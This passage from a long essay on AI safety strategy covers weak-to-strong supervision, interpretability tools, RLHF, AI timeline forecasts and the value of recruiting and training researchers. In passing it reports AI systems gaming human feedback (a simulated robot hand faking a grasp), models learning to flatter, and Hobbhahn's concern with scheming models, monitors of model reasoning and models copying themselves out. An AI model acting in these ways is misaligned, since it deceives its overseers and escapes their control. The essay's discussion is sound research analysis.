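Suppose the teacher gets 60 per cent of questions right and the pupil could reach 90 per cent if trained on correct labels. If the pupil reaches 75 per cent when trained on the teacher's labels, it has recovered half of the gap. A pupil that copied the teacher's answers, including the mistakes, would score 60 per cent and recover none of it.

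On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on GPT-2's answers typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models, and more when the researchers encouraged it to be confident in its own answers. It recovered much less when trained to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, the task closest to how companies train their products. The results gave some hope that weak supervisors can bring out the abilities of stronger systems, but also suggested that existing methods alone would probably not be enough. The analogy to humans supervising future systems is imperfect, because human mistakes might be easier for a future system to imitate than GPT-2's were for GPT-4.

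The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then dissolved the group and moved its remaining members to other teams. Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never provided the promised 20 per cent and had repeatedly turned down requests for more computing power. These people were mostly unhappy with the company, but Leike's public statement supports part of their account.

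The plan had more than three years left to run, so nobody learned whether it would have worked. Much of the research continued elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to lead similar work, and other researchers could use the team's experimental set-up because its method and code had been published.

### DeepMind's sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's bet concerned interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a neural network. At any moment a language model represents what it is processing as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely corresponds to a single idea. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to rewrite the list as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary:

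x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the list of activations and b is a constant. Each d is a direction that researchers hope corresponds to one idea, such as legal language or a request for help. The f terms measure how strongly each idea is present, and training pushes nearly all of them to zero. If the method worked well enough, a researcher might be able to tell from the f terms that a model was planning to deceive its user.

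In 2024 DeepMind's interpretability team, which Neel Nanda leads, put much of its effort into sparse autoencoders. It published Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 of them for the company's open Gemma 2 models. The team was betting that the dictionary an autoencoder learns would contain the ideas a model really uses, and that knowing those ideas would help with practical safety work.

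In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a test of the second assumption, in which they tried to use a model's activations to detect harmful intent in users' requests. For comparison they used a linear probe, a much older and simpler method that learns one weighted sum of the activations from labelled examples. The probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request absent from its training data. Detectors built on sparse autoencoders did worse, especially on those unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoders on conversations narrowed the gap but did not close it.

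The team decided to give fundamental work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It still thought they could help someone explore a model without knowing what to look for. Probes can't be used this way because they need labelled examples of what they are meant to find. By the end of 2025 Nanda and his colleagues were recommending a more pragmatic kind of interpretability, in which researchers start from a concrete safety problem and try the simplest method first.

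In the same month as DeepMind's negative results, Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder to trace steps in the reasoning of one of its models. The researchers found, for example, that the model picked a rhyming word before writing the line that would end with it, but they reported that the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. These findings are compatible with DeepMind's, since a tool can be worse than a probe at spotting a known problem and still show researchers something they hadn't thought of.

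### Learning from human preferences

The fifth bet became normal practice across the industry. In 2017 six researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, among them Paul Christiano and Leike, published *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. They wanted to train a system to do things that people can recognise but can't easily specify in code. A person watched two short clips of the system's behaviour and picked the better one. A second network learned to predict such choices by giving each clip a score R, with

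P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

The system then practised whatever earned a high score. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make.

OpenAI later applied the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to language models. In 2022 its researchers reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. The smaller model also made up facts less often. OpenAI used the same approach to train ChatGPT later that year, and other developers adopted it.

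The programme clearly made AI systems more useful and better behaved, but whether it made the world safer is much harder to say. It helped to turn language models into popular products, which brought money and competition into AI. In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, Casper listed alignment algorithms of this type among investments whose benefit to safety is doubtful at best. Christiano defended the work in 2023. He accepted that it had sped up AI somewhat but thought the effect was small, and he argued that researchers needed a basic method before they could study the harder cases, in which people can't judge the system's work.

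Much of this disagreement is about how soon companies would have developed RLHF without the safety researchers. The sooner they would have done so, the less the researchers sped up AI, and the less credit they deserve for making chatbots better behaved. Defenders of the work therefore can't easily say that the harm would have happened anyway while claiming the benefits in full.

The method also rewards behaviour that only looks good to the person judging it, a weakness its inventors saw at once. In one early experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it appeared to grasp the ball. Researchers at Anthropic later found that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one, and that models trained on such preferences learn to flatter. The programme therefore succeeded and also revealed the next problem to work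 on, which Leike went on to study with the Superalignment team.

### How the five compare

| Programme | People and time | Why it stopped | What outlived it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's new foundations | Most of a team that reached about 20, nearly four years | Its leaders lost hope in it | Reserves, experienced staff, little public knowledge |
| Redwood's injury filter | 12 authors, about a year | It missed its target | An attack tool, a diagnosis of the mistakes, staff who tried other approaches |
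| OpenAI's Superalignment | 12 authors on its main paper, ten months of a planned four years | Its leaders left and the company closed it | An experimental method, researchers who continued elsewhere |
| DeepMind's sparse autoencoders | 8 authors on the negative results, a year or more | A simpler method worked better | Free tools, a habit of comparing new methods with simple ones |
| RLHF | 6 authors at first, then the whole industry | It hasn't stopped | A standard method and a clearer view of its limits |

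We chose these five famous cases because people have written about them. Ambitious projects attract attention and are also more likely to miss their targets, so the sample may make concentrated effort look less effective than it is. But the sample also leaves out small projects that failed quietly. We also don't know what the researchers would have achieved otherwise, for example if MIRI's researchers had spent 2017 to 2020 studying, resting and finishing varied projects.

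Within those limits, the record gives Salamon some support. None of the five groups produced what it had hoped would make powerful AI safe, though RLHF achieved its narrower aim and OpenAI closed Superalignment before anyone could tell whether it would succeed. Five cases are too few to estimate p precisely. Even if each programme had a 45 per cent chance of success, all five would fail about one time in twenty. The count is hard to reconcile with great confidence in any particular programme, but it can't distinguish a p of 0.02 from a p of 0.2, and in the earlier illustration, whether the engineer should join the project often depends on that difference.

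The record on learning is more encouraging. Redwood and DeepMind found out within about a year that something was wrong, and they could tell others roughly what it was. Both had a measurable target, and DeepMind also had a simple rival method to compare with its own. MIRI had neither, and it took almost four years to find out that something was wrong and still couldn't identify the cause. So the objection that people improve their understanding of a problem by trying things holds for some bets and much less for others. Before the work begins, a director can make learning more likely by deciding what result would make her stop and by arranging for outsiders to see enough to disagree.

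Many of the people also seem to have stayed useful. Nix and Shlegeris went from one failed programme to another and learned from both, and Leike worked on two of the five and then continued at a third company. Their careers suggest that direct work can build general capacity, an effect that Cook and Corlouer's equations leave out. But later papers show only the people who stayed. Nobody has traced those who left MIRI in 2020 or Redwood during its layoffs, and anyone who burned out would be among the hardest to find. MIRI's experience also suggests that specialists are more vulnerable than generalists, since some of its staff had to leave when it dropped the work they were best at.

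Superalignment failed for a different reason from the others, and its failure is almost no evidence about whether the team's map was good. An engineer has to estimate her employer's commitment as well as the quality of the idea. If a project needs four years and the company has a 20 per cent chance of closing it each year, the project has only a 41 per cent chance of being finished. If the idea has a 10 per cent chance of being right, the chance that it is right and the team finishes is about 4 per cent. With c at 0.3, this lowers the value of s above which building general capacity is the better choice from 0.33 to 0.14. Unlike a deadline that everyone can see coming, a closure can also make unfinished work worthless without warning. The risk is much smaller for a project that produces something other people can use every few months.

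## 2025 and 2026: whether a near deadline favours immediate work

In November 2026 several prominent forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a small group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, concluded that AI might take over the work of AI researchers within about a year. They had changed their minds before. Between April and November 2025 one of them, Eli Lifland, pushed back his median date for AI that outperforms top experts from 2031 to 2035. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo brought forward his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. By that he means AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

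The large change followed a report that METR published on 5 November. Its researchers estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, and guessed that AI systems accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. At that point a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The group gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

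Outsiders can't check much of this. Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company removed the most important evidence from the published report. METR's own estimate was also imprecise, since its researchers wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old speed. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that people should shorten their timelines, but he worried that some were overreacting and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half.

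Many forecasts also depend on METR's *time horizons*. A system's horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the system completes half the time. METR said in May 2026 that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Lifland and colleagues wrote in August that the method had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what horizon a system would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He found that in real research, AI could handle only much shorter tasks than the forecasts implied, and that the gap had grown between June and October.

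Other forecasters expect to wait longer. The table also includes estimates from the forecasting site Metaculus, from a panel of experts and successful forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, and from Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines*, published on 19 March 2026.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
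| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | Median October 2032 |
| Ord, March 2026 | AI that could take over the world and has doubled the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April to May 2026 | AI better than a top professional at every mainly non-physical job | Median 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters, if it comes before 2100 |

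The rows describe different events, and AI that can do AI research would probably come before the others, so the forecasters disagree less than the dates suggest. There is also some reason to discount the latest dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) checked forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, that experts had also underestimated it, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. But 18 months is a short test, and someone who underestimated recent progress could still be right that the last steps will be slow.

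This leaves a careful person quite unsure. In Cook's capacity model, a team should prefer a plan built for a median of 2027 to one built for 2039 only if it is at least 77 per cent confident in the earlier timeline. Someone who thinks the AI Futures Project and Ord are equally likely to be right is well below that threshold.

### The case for acting on the early date

Marius Hobbhahn (January 2025) argued in *What's the short timeline plan?* that people should prepare for advanced AI to arrive soon even if they don't think it likely. Hobbhahn, who works at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, thought AI might be able to replace a top researcher at an AI company by 2027. He noted that progress had beaten most expectations, that the companies were forecasting such dates and that several people who had left them still agreed. He asked readers with longer timelines only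 to give his scenario a chance of more than 10 per cent. At those odds, he argued, the companies ought to have detailed public plans for it, and none had.

He imagined a company that fully expected to build AGI by 2027, would carry out any plan he gave it and would accept a delay of at most three months. He thought the plan had to do at least two things. It had to stop anyone, including the AI itself, from copying the company's most capable model out of the building. It also had to ensure that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research wasn't *scheming*, or secretly working against the people in charge of it. That AI could then do the remaining research, perhaps a century's worth in under a year.

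Hobbhahn assumed that safety researchers would make no major breakthroughs in the two or three years left and would have to improve existing tools, such as programs that monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. This weakens Salamon's objection about poor maps. With twenty years left, the engineer has to guess which of many approaches will solve alignment. Most of them can't mature in two years, so a near deadline lets her ask a smaller question, such as whether a monitor catches a model that lies about its work.

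However, answering the smaller question helps only if the AI can then be trusted to answer the larger one, and Hobbhahn's list doesn't establish that. He called his post, *What's the short timeline plan?*, low-effort and said its suggestions had almost no theoretical grounding. A reader noted that the post assumed governments wouldn't react in time, and so left out all the work that might make them react, or react well.

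The rest of the case concerns how much each hour achieves. If AI arrives soon, fewer people will have worked on safety by then, society will be less prepared, and the risk of a takeover by AI systems is probably higher. The smaller amount of safety work can make a large difference on its own. Suppose the field has 1,100 people and grows by 20 per cent a year. It will do about 2,400 researcher-years of work in the next two years and about 28,600 in the next ten. If the chance of success rises with the logarithm of total work, as Cotton-Barratt proposed, an extra year of the engineer's work is worth about twelve times as much with a deadline in two years as with one in ten. Even if she gives the early date only a 20 per cent chance, she should prioritise work that would help in that case, because 0.2 × 12 is three times 0.8 × 1.

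That calculation assumes all earlier work is useless. If the field has already done 5,000 researcher-years of work that would help in either case, the factor of twelve drops to about 4.5, and the early date comes out only slightly ahead, at 0.9 to 0.8. The strength of the argument therefore depends a good deal on how much existing research one considers useful. Someone with a very low opinion of it has a stronger reason to hurry, provided she thinks her own work will be better.

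### A careers adviser places a bet

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, changed its whole strategy on similar grounds. Niel Bowerman (2025) announced the decision on 20 March in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, and said companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030. The organisation had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but had also advised on many others. 80,000 Hours (2025) explained in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that people had a chance to influence AGI before laws and norms were settled, and that it lacked the research capacity to cover AI properly alongside everything else.

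They stopped almost all research into careers unrelated to AI and set a much higher standard for new articles and podcasts on other subjects. They kept their old material online and still listed other jobs, though fewer. They also suggested that other people and organisations consider choosing work that would produce results sooner. They wrote that they were "taking a bet" and might be wrong.

After January 2026 the staff replaced "by 2030" with "within the next decade", explaining that they now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, with less than half their probability on either period. They kept the strategy, which is defensible because the case for concentrating on AI is nearly as strong if AGI arrives in 2034 as if it arrives in 2029. But the advice to choose work that produces results quickly depends much more on the date. A doctorate begun in 2025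 would be finished in time for AGI in 2034, but perhaps not for AGI in 2029.

A careers adviser also influences people beyond its own staff. Other researchers can make up for one group that wrongly bets on an early date, but if an adviser persuades thousands of readers to make the same bet, there may be nobody left doing work that takes longer to produce results. 80,000 Hours saw part of this problem and invited others to start advice services for the fields it was leaving.

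### What else changes with the date

In their rough note of 22 January 2026, Forethought's researchers set aside how likely each timeline is and asked whether people can do the most good in the early scenarios. They accept that these scenarios are more neglected and more dangerous, but argue that people who consider only those two factors overlook several others that also change with the timeline.

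They expect the world to look different depending on which of three dates AI research is fully automated. If it happens in 2027, they expect an American company to get there first, in a world much like today's, and progress to become very fast afterwards. If it happens in 2035, governments will have had years to get used to AI, and China has a substantial chance of leading. If it happens in 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and progress afterwards will probably be slower.

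The researchers then separate two ways of doing good:

takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if there is no takeover

trajectory impact = increase in that value × probability of no takeover

Preventing an AI takeover achieves less if the future is still poor, perhaps because a handful of people have seized power. Similarly, making it harder for people to seize power achieves nothing if AI takes over. Most arguments about urgency are only about how much people can reduce the risk of AI takeover.

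Two of the researchers, Mia and Will, estimated how good the future would be without a takeover. Each multiplied four probabilities: that the world avoids extreme concentration of power, that it avoids other catastrophes such as war and engineered pandemics, that people with good enough values end up in charge, and that those people don't go wrong later.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
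| Mia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Will | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Both rated 2035 the best. In 2027 a small group would find it easier to seize power during a sudden burst of progress, and by 2045 authoritarian governments would probably have more influence. (Mia's probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, which doesn't change the order.)

Suppose a researcher could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point if the deadline is 2035. By these estimates, she would have to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points if the deadline is 2027 to do as much good. If she also thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, the required cut doubles to between 2.6 and 3.1 points.

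Forethought's researchers think that people who already know the field well and can start at once might meet the first condition, and should probably focus on early dates. The engineer is a newcomer, and if she needs a year to become useful, she may miss most of a two-year window but little of a nine-year one. Resources also grow in the meantime. The note puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community at 10 to 25 per cent a year, which would make it two to six times as large after eight years. For work on improving the future rather than preventing takeover, the researchers tentatively favour planning for about 2045, because the world is then more likely to have avoided a takeover.

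The case for urgency still stands. A correction of 30 to 50 per cent is small next to a factor of 4.5 or 12 from having fewer people at work, though those factors come from invented figures. The researchers wrote that they might have ranked the 2027 future highest if they had used a slightly different model or made their estimates on another day. But their reason for people in different positions to plan for different dates doesn't depend on the exact figures.

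They also noticed that work aimed at an early deadline keeps some value if the deadline turns out to be late, because it builds a research community that can move to other problems, while work aimed at a late deadline often has no value if AI comes early. That favours early work, but only if the community is still in a state to move on. If the engineer works herself to exhaustion for a 2027 deadline and nothing happens, she will be in no state to do so. Even on the most alarming forecast in the table above, there is a serious possibility that nothing happens by then. Putting off all the long-term work also has a downside, since some of it has to start now to be ready in 2035.

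### Slow work under uncertainty

Ord thinks people shouldn't argue about whether timelines are short or long. Well-informed experts disagree, and anyone confident in a narrow range of dates must believe she sees things more clearly than most of them. Individual experts are uncertain too. In March 2026 Kokotajlo's distribution for AI as good as top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27 per cent chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10 per cent chance that it would take more than about 25 years. Ord's 80 per cent range for transformative AI runs from three years to a hundred.

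He concludes from this that governments and academics should do more to guard against early arrival, when they would be least prepared. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond guarding against it and started to bet on it. He isn't sure, because nobody can see the whole field's work at once, but he suspects they undervalue projects that take five years or more to produce results, including doctorates, new organisations, foundational research and the training of students.

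His main example is his past decision not to write another book because he thought AI was too close. A book takes about five years to have much influence, counting the writing, the publisher's delays and the time people take to read it. He gave transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so the book would still have 80 per cent of the value he would otherwise expect. He had hesitated over his earlier book, *The Precipice*, for the same reason, and now regards it as one of the best things he has done.

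The result depends on whose forecast one uses. With Kokotajlo's median of 2030, a book begun in March 2026 was more likely than not to be too late. It also depends on what the author would otherwise have done, as Ord acknowledges, because quick work is worth more in the neglected early scenarios. Let *q* be the chance that the deadline comes before a slow project pays off, and *m* the number of times more that quick work achieves if the deadline is early than if it is late. Count quick work as worth 1 in the late case. A slow project with no value in the early case is then the better choice if its value in the late case exceeds

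1 + m × q / (1 − q)

| Chance that the deadline comes first (q) | m = 1 | m = 3 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.75 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| 80% | 5 | 13 | 41 |

Forethought's correction reduces the factors of 4.5 and 12, which puts *m* between about 3 and 9. At Ord's odds, a slow project has to be two or three times as good as the best quick one. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after she allows for timelines, since people's best option is often several times better than their second. At even odds, a slow project has to be 4 to 10 times as good, and most doctorates probably aren't. A few projects would meet almost any threshold, such as the charitable giving pledge that Ord and a friend founded in 2009, which more than 10,000 people have since joined. But founders can rarely tell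 in advance whether they are starting one of these.

The table treats the choice as one person's, but the field can do better by following more than one plan. A person who splits her time between a book and a series of urgent experiments may finish neither, and half a book is worth very little. A field with a thousand people can put some of them on each, and diminishing returns are another reason to do so. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded on 2 July 2026, Ord said that people should therefore specialise. He granted that work aimed at an early arrival of transformative AI is more concrete and more neglected, and he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months. But he objected to telling everyone to work only on what produces results within a year or two.

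This helps meet a demand Mowshowitz made in November, that a plan should neither presume that AI won't arrive in 2027 nor fail if AI takes longer. No doctoral student can satisfy both conditions, but the field can if its funders and advisers make sure that enough people are preparing for each case. That mix has to be arranged deliberately, because many people may change their plans in the same direction when everyone reads the same alarming report in the same week.

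Ord also points out that the later AI arrives, the less the world will resemble today's. By 2035 different companies may lead, AI may work on different principles, and China may have invaded Taiwan. Nine years before he wrote, there were no large language models. He therefore advises people who take late dates seriously to be less excited about projects tailored to today's companies and politicians, and to spend less time on the daily news. This also supports building the general capacity Salamon describes, much of which will still be useful when the details of current AI systems no longer matter. Ord doesn't conclude that people can relax, because nobody knows whether AI will arrive soon or late, and time matters in both cases.

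### Doubts about having a deadline at all

Ord still plans around a deadline, though an uncertain one. In his 2025 essay on AI safety as an institutional challenge, Stephen Casper argues that there may be no single moment at which humanity succeeds or fails. He expects powerful AI to spread, as earlier transformative technologies did, and to reach some people who are reckless or malicious. Methods that make AI obey its operator won't protect anyone from these people. He compares AI with nuclear weapons, which work very reliably but remain dangerous because of the institutions that control them. So he wants the community to help build governments' capacity to oversee AI, make companies more open and prepare for disasters. This work has no end point, so the people doing it need a pace they can sustain for decades.

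Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, objected that safety needs both kinds of work. He argued that inventing better precautions for research on dangerous viruses is worthwhile even though laboratories sometimes do that research without adequate precautions. Casper replied that he was glad such methods exist but objected to how much of the effort goes into them. He also thought it more likely than not that alignment methods are already good enough. Byrnes strongly rejected that claim, and few people who fear an AI takeover would accept it.

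Another commenter thought there really would be a critical period, lasting a few decades at most, after which much more capable minds would run things and today's institutional problems would no longer matter. On this view, the work does have an end. But even a few decades is far too long to sprint, so the two views differ less about pace than they seem to.

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, makes a related complaint about people who believe the end is near. She says the volunteers who feel the urgency most strongly often grow frustrated with protests, which start small and need a lot of cooperation. They would rather post something that might go viral, and they move from one short project to another without finishing a plan that would achieve more. She suspects that many repeat "three years" to themselves because it means they only have to keep going for that long. She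 thinks some are so burnt out that they have begun to see an upside to dying. Her evidence is her own experience as an organiser, and campaigners may differ from researchers, but her account is consistent with Salamon's warning that alarm makes people worse at choosing what to do.

When someone asked whether that meant nobody should work on the earliest scenarios, Elmore asked in reply whether the people who say they are doing so are really working or just panicking. She said that if nothing useful could be done within three years, people should stop wasting time on it and do something that takes longer. That conclusion follows if the premise is true, but Hobbhahn's post lists many things a company could do in that time.

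The main reply to both Casper and Elmore is that work that matures after the deadline is worth nothing if the deadline is real. A regulator ready to inspect AI companies in 2032 doesn't help if AI systems take over in 2028. Casper can answer only by denying that there is such a deadline, and his argument from the history of technology makes that plausible but not safe to assume.

Elmore has a better answer, because her own strategy takes three to six years and is meant to produce benefits throughout. If a six-year campaign produces them evenly and AI arrives after two years, the campaign will still have achieved a third of its aims, whereas an unpublished book will have achieved nothing. People can often arrange slow work this way. According to Mother Jones, companies now decide how much outsiders such as METR may see. A campaign for independent audits could win access to one company's evidence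 next year and a legal right to it several years later, and the access would be useful even if AI arrived before the legal right.

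## 2026: the record of recruiting and training, and doubts about it

Recruiting and training people takes time, so a near deadline ought to count against it. Asya Bergal, whose team at Coefficient Giving gave away more than $150 million in 2025, thinks the field still does far too little of it. In March 2026 she argued in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that many of the people whom research and policy organisations narrowly decide to hire would do more good by founding field-building organisations or joining them early. She had in mind employers such as Apollo Research, METR, Redwood, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic's safety teams.

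Bergal made a similar choice. When she joined in 2021, she split her time evenly between field-building and grants for technical research. She later moved entirely to field-building, partly because she thought that team had several times as much impact, perhaps ten times. She thinks research grants look significantly better now than they did then. Her team has 11 people, a third of the staff who make Coefficient Giving's AI grants.

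### When recruiting beats research

Bergal starts from the multiplier effect of recruiting an equally talented friend. This effect depends on how good the recruiter's own research would have been and how easily they can persuade people. Bergal gives evidence that people are fairly easy to persuade. She has no rigorous way to compare field-building with research, so she offers her own intuition and the opinions of several colleagues.

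Her claim about marginal hires can also count against recruiting. If the next applicant for the research job is nearly as good as the engineer, the engineer adds little by taking it, which is a reason to recruit instead. But if her recruits apply for the same jobs, each of them adds little too. Recruiting is clearly better only if she finds people who are much stronger than those they displace, who start new organisations, or who can do jobs that are hard to fill. Some of Bergal's examples fit this description. Marius Hobbhahn told Bergal that Apollo, which he runs, wouldn't exist without the training programme MATS, where he developed its research agenda and found some of its first members.

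A reader asked whether short timelines favour direct work, and was told that they count somewhat against outreach to school pupils, but that other newcomers often do useful work in under a year. If so, short timelines are a much weaker objection to recruiting. Suppose the engineer's friend needs a year of training and AI arrives in three years. He works for two years to her three, so recruiting him adds two thirds as much as her own work, but it adds nothing if he first needs a four-year doctorate.

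The reply gave only an impression, but MATS reports that 61 per cent of the scholars in a 2024 extension of its programme were working full-time on AI safety within five months of finishing, and that 17 per cent had no job by that December. The scholars had already had several months of training and support, and a full-time researcher isn't necessarily a useful one. Another reader expected that about half of the coming year's newcomers would never catch up with AI systems as researchers.

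### A funder's survey of influences

Bergal's main evidence that recruitment works comes from surveys her team ran in 2020 and 2023. Each covered a few hundred people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed fairly likely to, including staff at AI companies and non-profits and some people early in their careers. One open-ended question asked them to list the four most important influences on their career, which could include things like a partner or their own curiosity.

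In 2023, 60 per cent of respondents listed at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. These are some of the answers from the 329 people in that survey:

| Influence | Share who listed it | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 25% | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% | 66 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% | 38 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% | 37 |
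| LessWrong | 4% | 12 |
| MATS | 2% | 6 |

Bergal acknowledges that her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do field-building themselves. She also notes that because respondents knew who was asking, they may have been more likely to think of programmes that Coefficient Giving funds. The answers mostly reflect events from 2020 to 2022, so she warns against treating them as current.

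The survey also leaves out people who went to a university group and then did something else, or were put off by it. If a group attracts 200 students and one of them ends up in AI safety, that person may list it as a major influence, but a funder still needs to know about the other 199. Even someone who lists a major influence might have entered the field without it. Julian Hazell, who makes AI policy grants at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that he would probably have got into the field anyway, but that a grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster. Speeding someone up by six months adds about 1 per cent to a forty-year career, but about 10 per cent if AI arrives in five years, so such help matters more when time is short.

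MATS's low score shows how quickly such data go out of date. MATS began in late 2021, so it had little time to influence anyone in the survey, but it has since become one of the field's main training programmes. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, told Bergal that MATS and Redwood represented two philosophies of how to get more technical safety research done, and that MATS looked at least competitive. He said any rule of thumb against working on MATS early seemed to have "gotten wrecked by posterity". This is a concession from someone who chose to hire researchers directly. But people remember MATS because it grew, and one success doesn't show that the next training programme will do as well.

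Shlegeris was more cautious about Bergal's advice to marginal hires. He didn't know how many of them could found or help lead a good field-building organisation, though he thought anyone able to do so should strongly consider it.

### Where MATS alumni go

MATS has supported more than 500 researchers. It reports that about 80 per cent of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security and that about 10 per cent have co-founded organisations or research teams.

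A 2024 MATS survey of alumni of its first four programmes shows how uncertain such figures can be. Only 72 people replied, 46 per cent of those surveyed. Of these, 49 per cent had a job or internship in alignment or the related field of AI control, and another 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently, making 78 per cent in total. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if everyone who didn't reply had left alignment, to 90 per cent, if they were all still in it. People who have left a field are probably less keen to fill in a survey about it, so the true figure is probably below 78 per cent.

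It is harder to find out what they would have done without the programme. In the same survey, 78 per cent said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened otherwise, but "possibly" is weak evidence. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme, and MATS made about 120 offers. People who can win a place might well have found another way into AI safety. MATS could test this by tracing the applicants who narrowly missed a place. If they enter the field at nearly the same rate as participants, the programme is mostly picking people who would have got there anyway.

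In 2025 MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them. The most common answer was greater research or technical skill (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). Of these, only skill clearly adds to what the field can do. A stronger CV may just help one good applicant beat another, although references also help employers avoid bad hires. MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

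Alumni in the 2024 survey also described downsides. One thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in an industry job. Another came away feeling out of place in the AI safety community and became less involved, though partly for other reasons.

### Too many beginners and too few managers

People who run training programmes count more than 20 research fellowships, with an expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. Stephen McAleese's estimates imply that the field adds roughly 450 posts a year. That makes about five fellows for every new post, or two or three if he has missed half the field. This ratio overstates the competition for posts, because some people do several fellowships and others go back to their degrees, but the field still seems unlikely to be able to employ most of them soon.

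The same organisers count only about seven fellowships for other kinds of work, with some 300 places. They say the hardest people to find are generalists, who manage programmes, run organisations, recruit staff and keep projects moving. In their experience, a research job attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a generalist job may attract hundreds of applications but often no more than five from people with the competence, commitment and knowledge of the field it requires. They were launching a residency for generalists when they wrote this, so they had a reason to stress the shortage.

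The 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 gave a somewhat different account. They said technical organisations mainly lacked senior researchers who could supervise others. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, so even organisations with enough money hire only people who need very little supervision. Most organisations still wanted researchers who could carry out experiments on an existing agenda, but demand was growing for people who support research and manage projects.

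Both accounts could be right. A field short of supervisors and managers gains little from another inexperienced researcher, however talented. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agrees with Bergal that people do too little field-building, but thinks researchers should spend more time on it while continuing their research. For senior people, this is better advice than leaving research to run a programme, because they are the ones who can supervise. Bergal's advice makes more sense for junior people who are good at organising.

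MATS added a founding and field-building track for autumn 2026 and moved to three fellowships a year. The new track may produce some of the missing generalists, but the extra fellowships will produce more researchers who need supervision.

Generalists take a larger career risk because they have no familiar career path to follow. A commenter suggested that Bergal's team insure generalists against failure. If someone the team had encouraged tried field-building, failed and couldn't find another decent job, the team would pay them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years. The commenter expected few long claims, because good people usually find work again. But a funder can afford this promise only if it backs people who are employable anyway.

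Some newcomers who stay in research also have a hard time. One MATS alumnus called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said the connections made at MATS made it bearable. Another had applied for safety jobs for years and found living on short grants too stressful. Burnout was also common in the August 2026 survey, so recruiters need to know how many people are still doing useful work after five years. Programmes can easily count applications, graduates and first jobs, but someone who leaves a safety job exhausted after six months still counts as a success on all three.

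### Whether recruiters sped up AI

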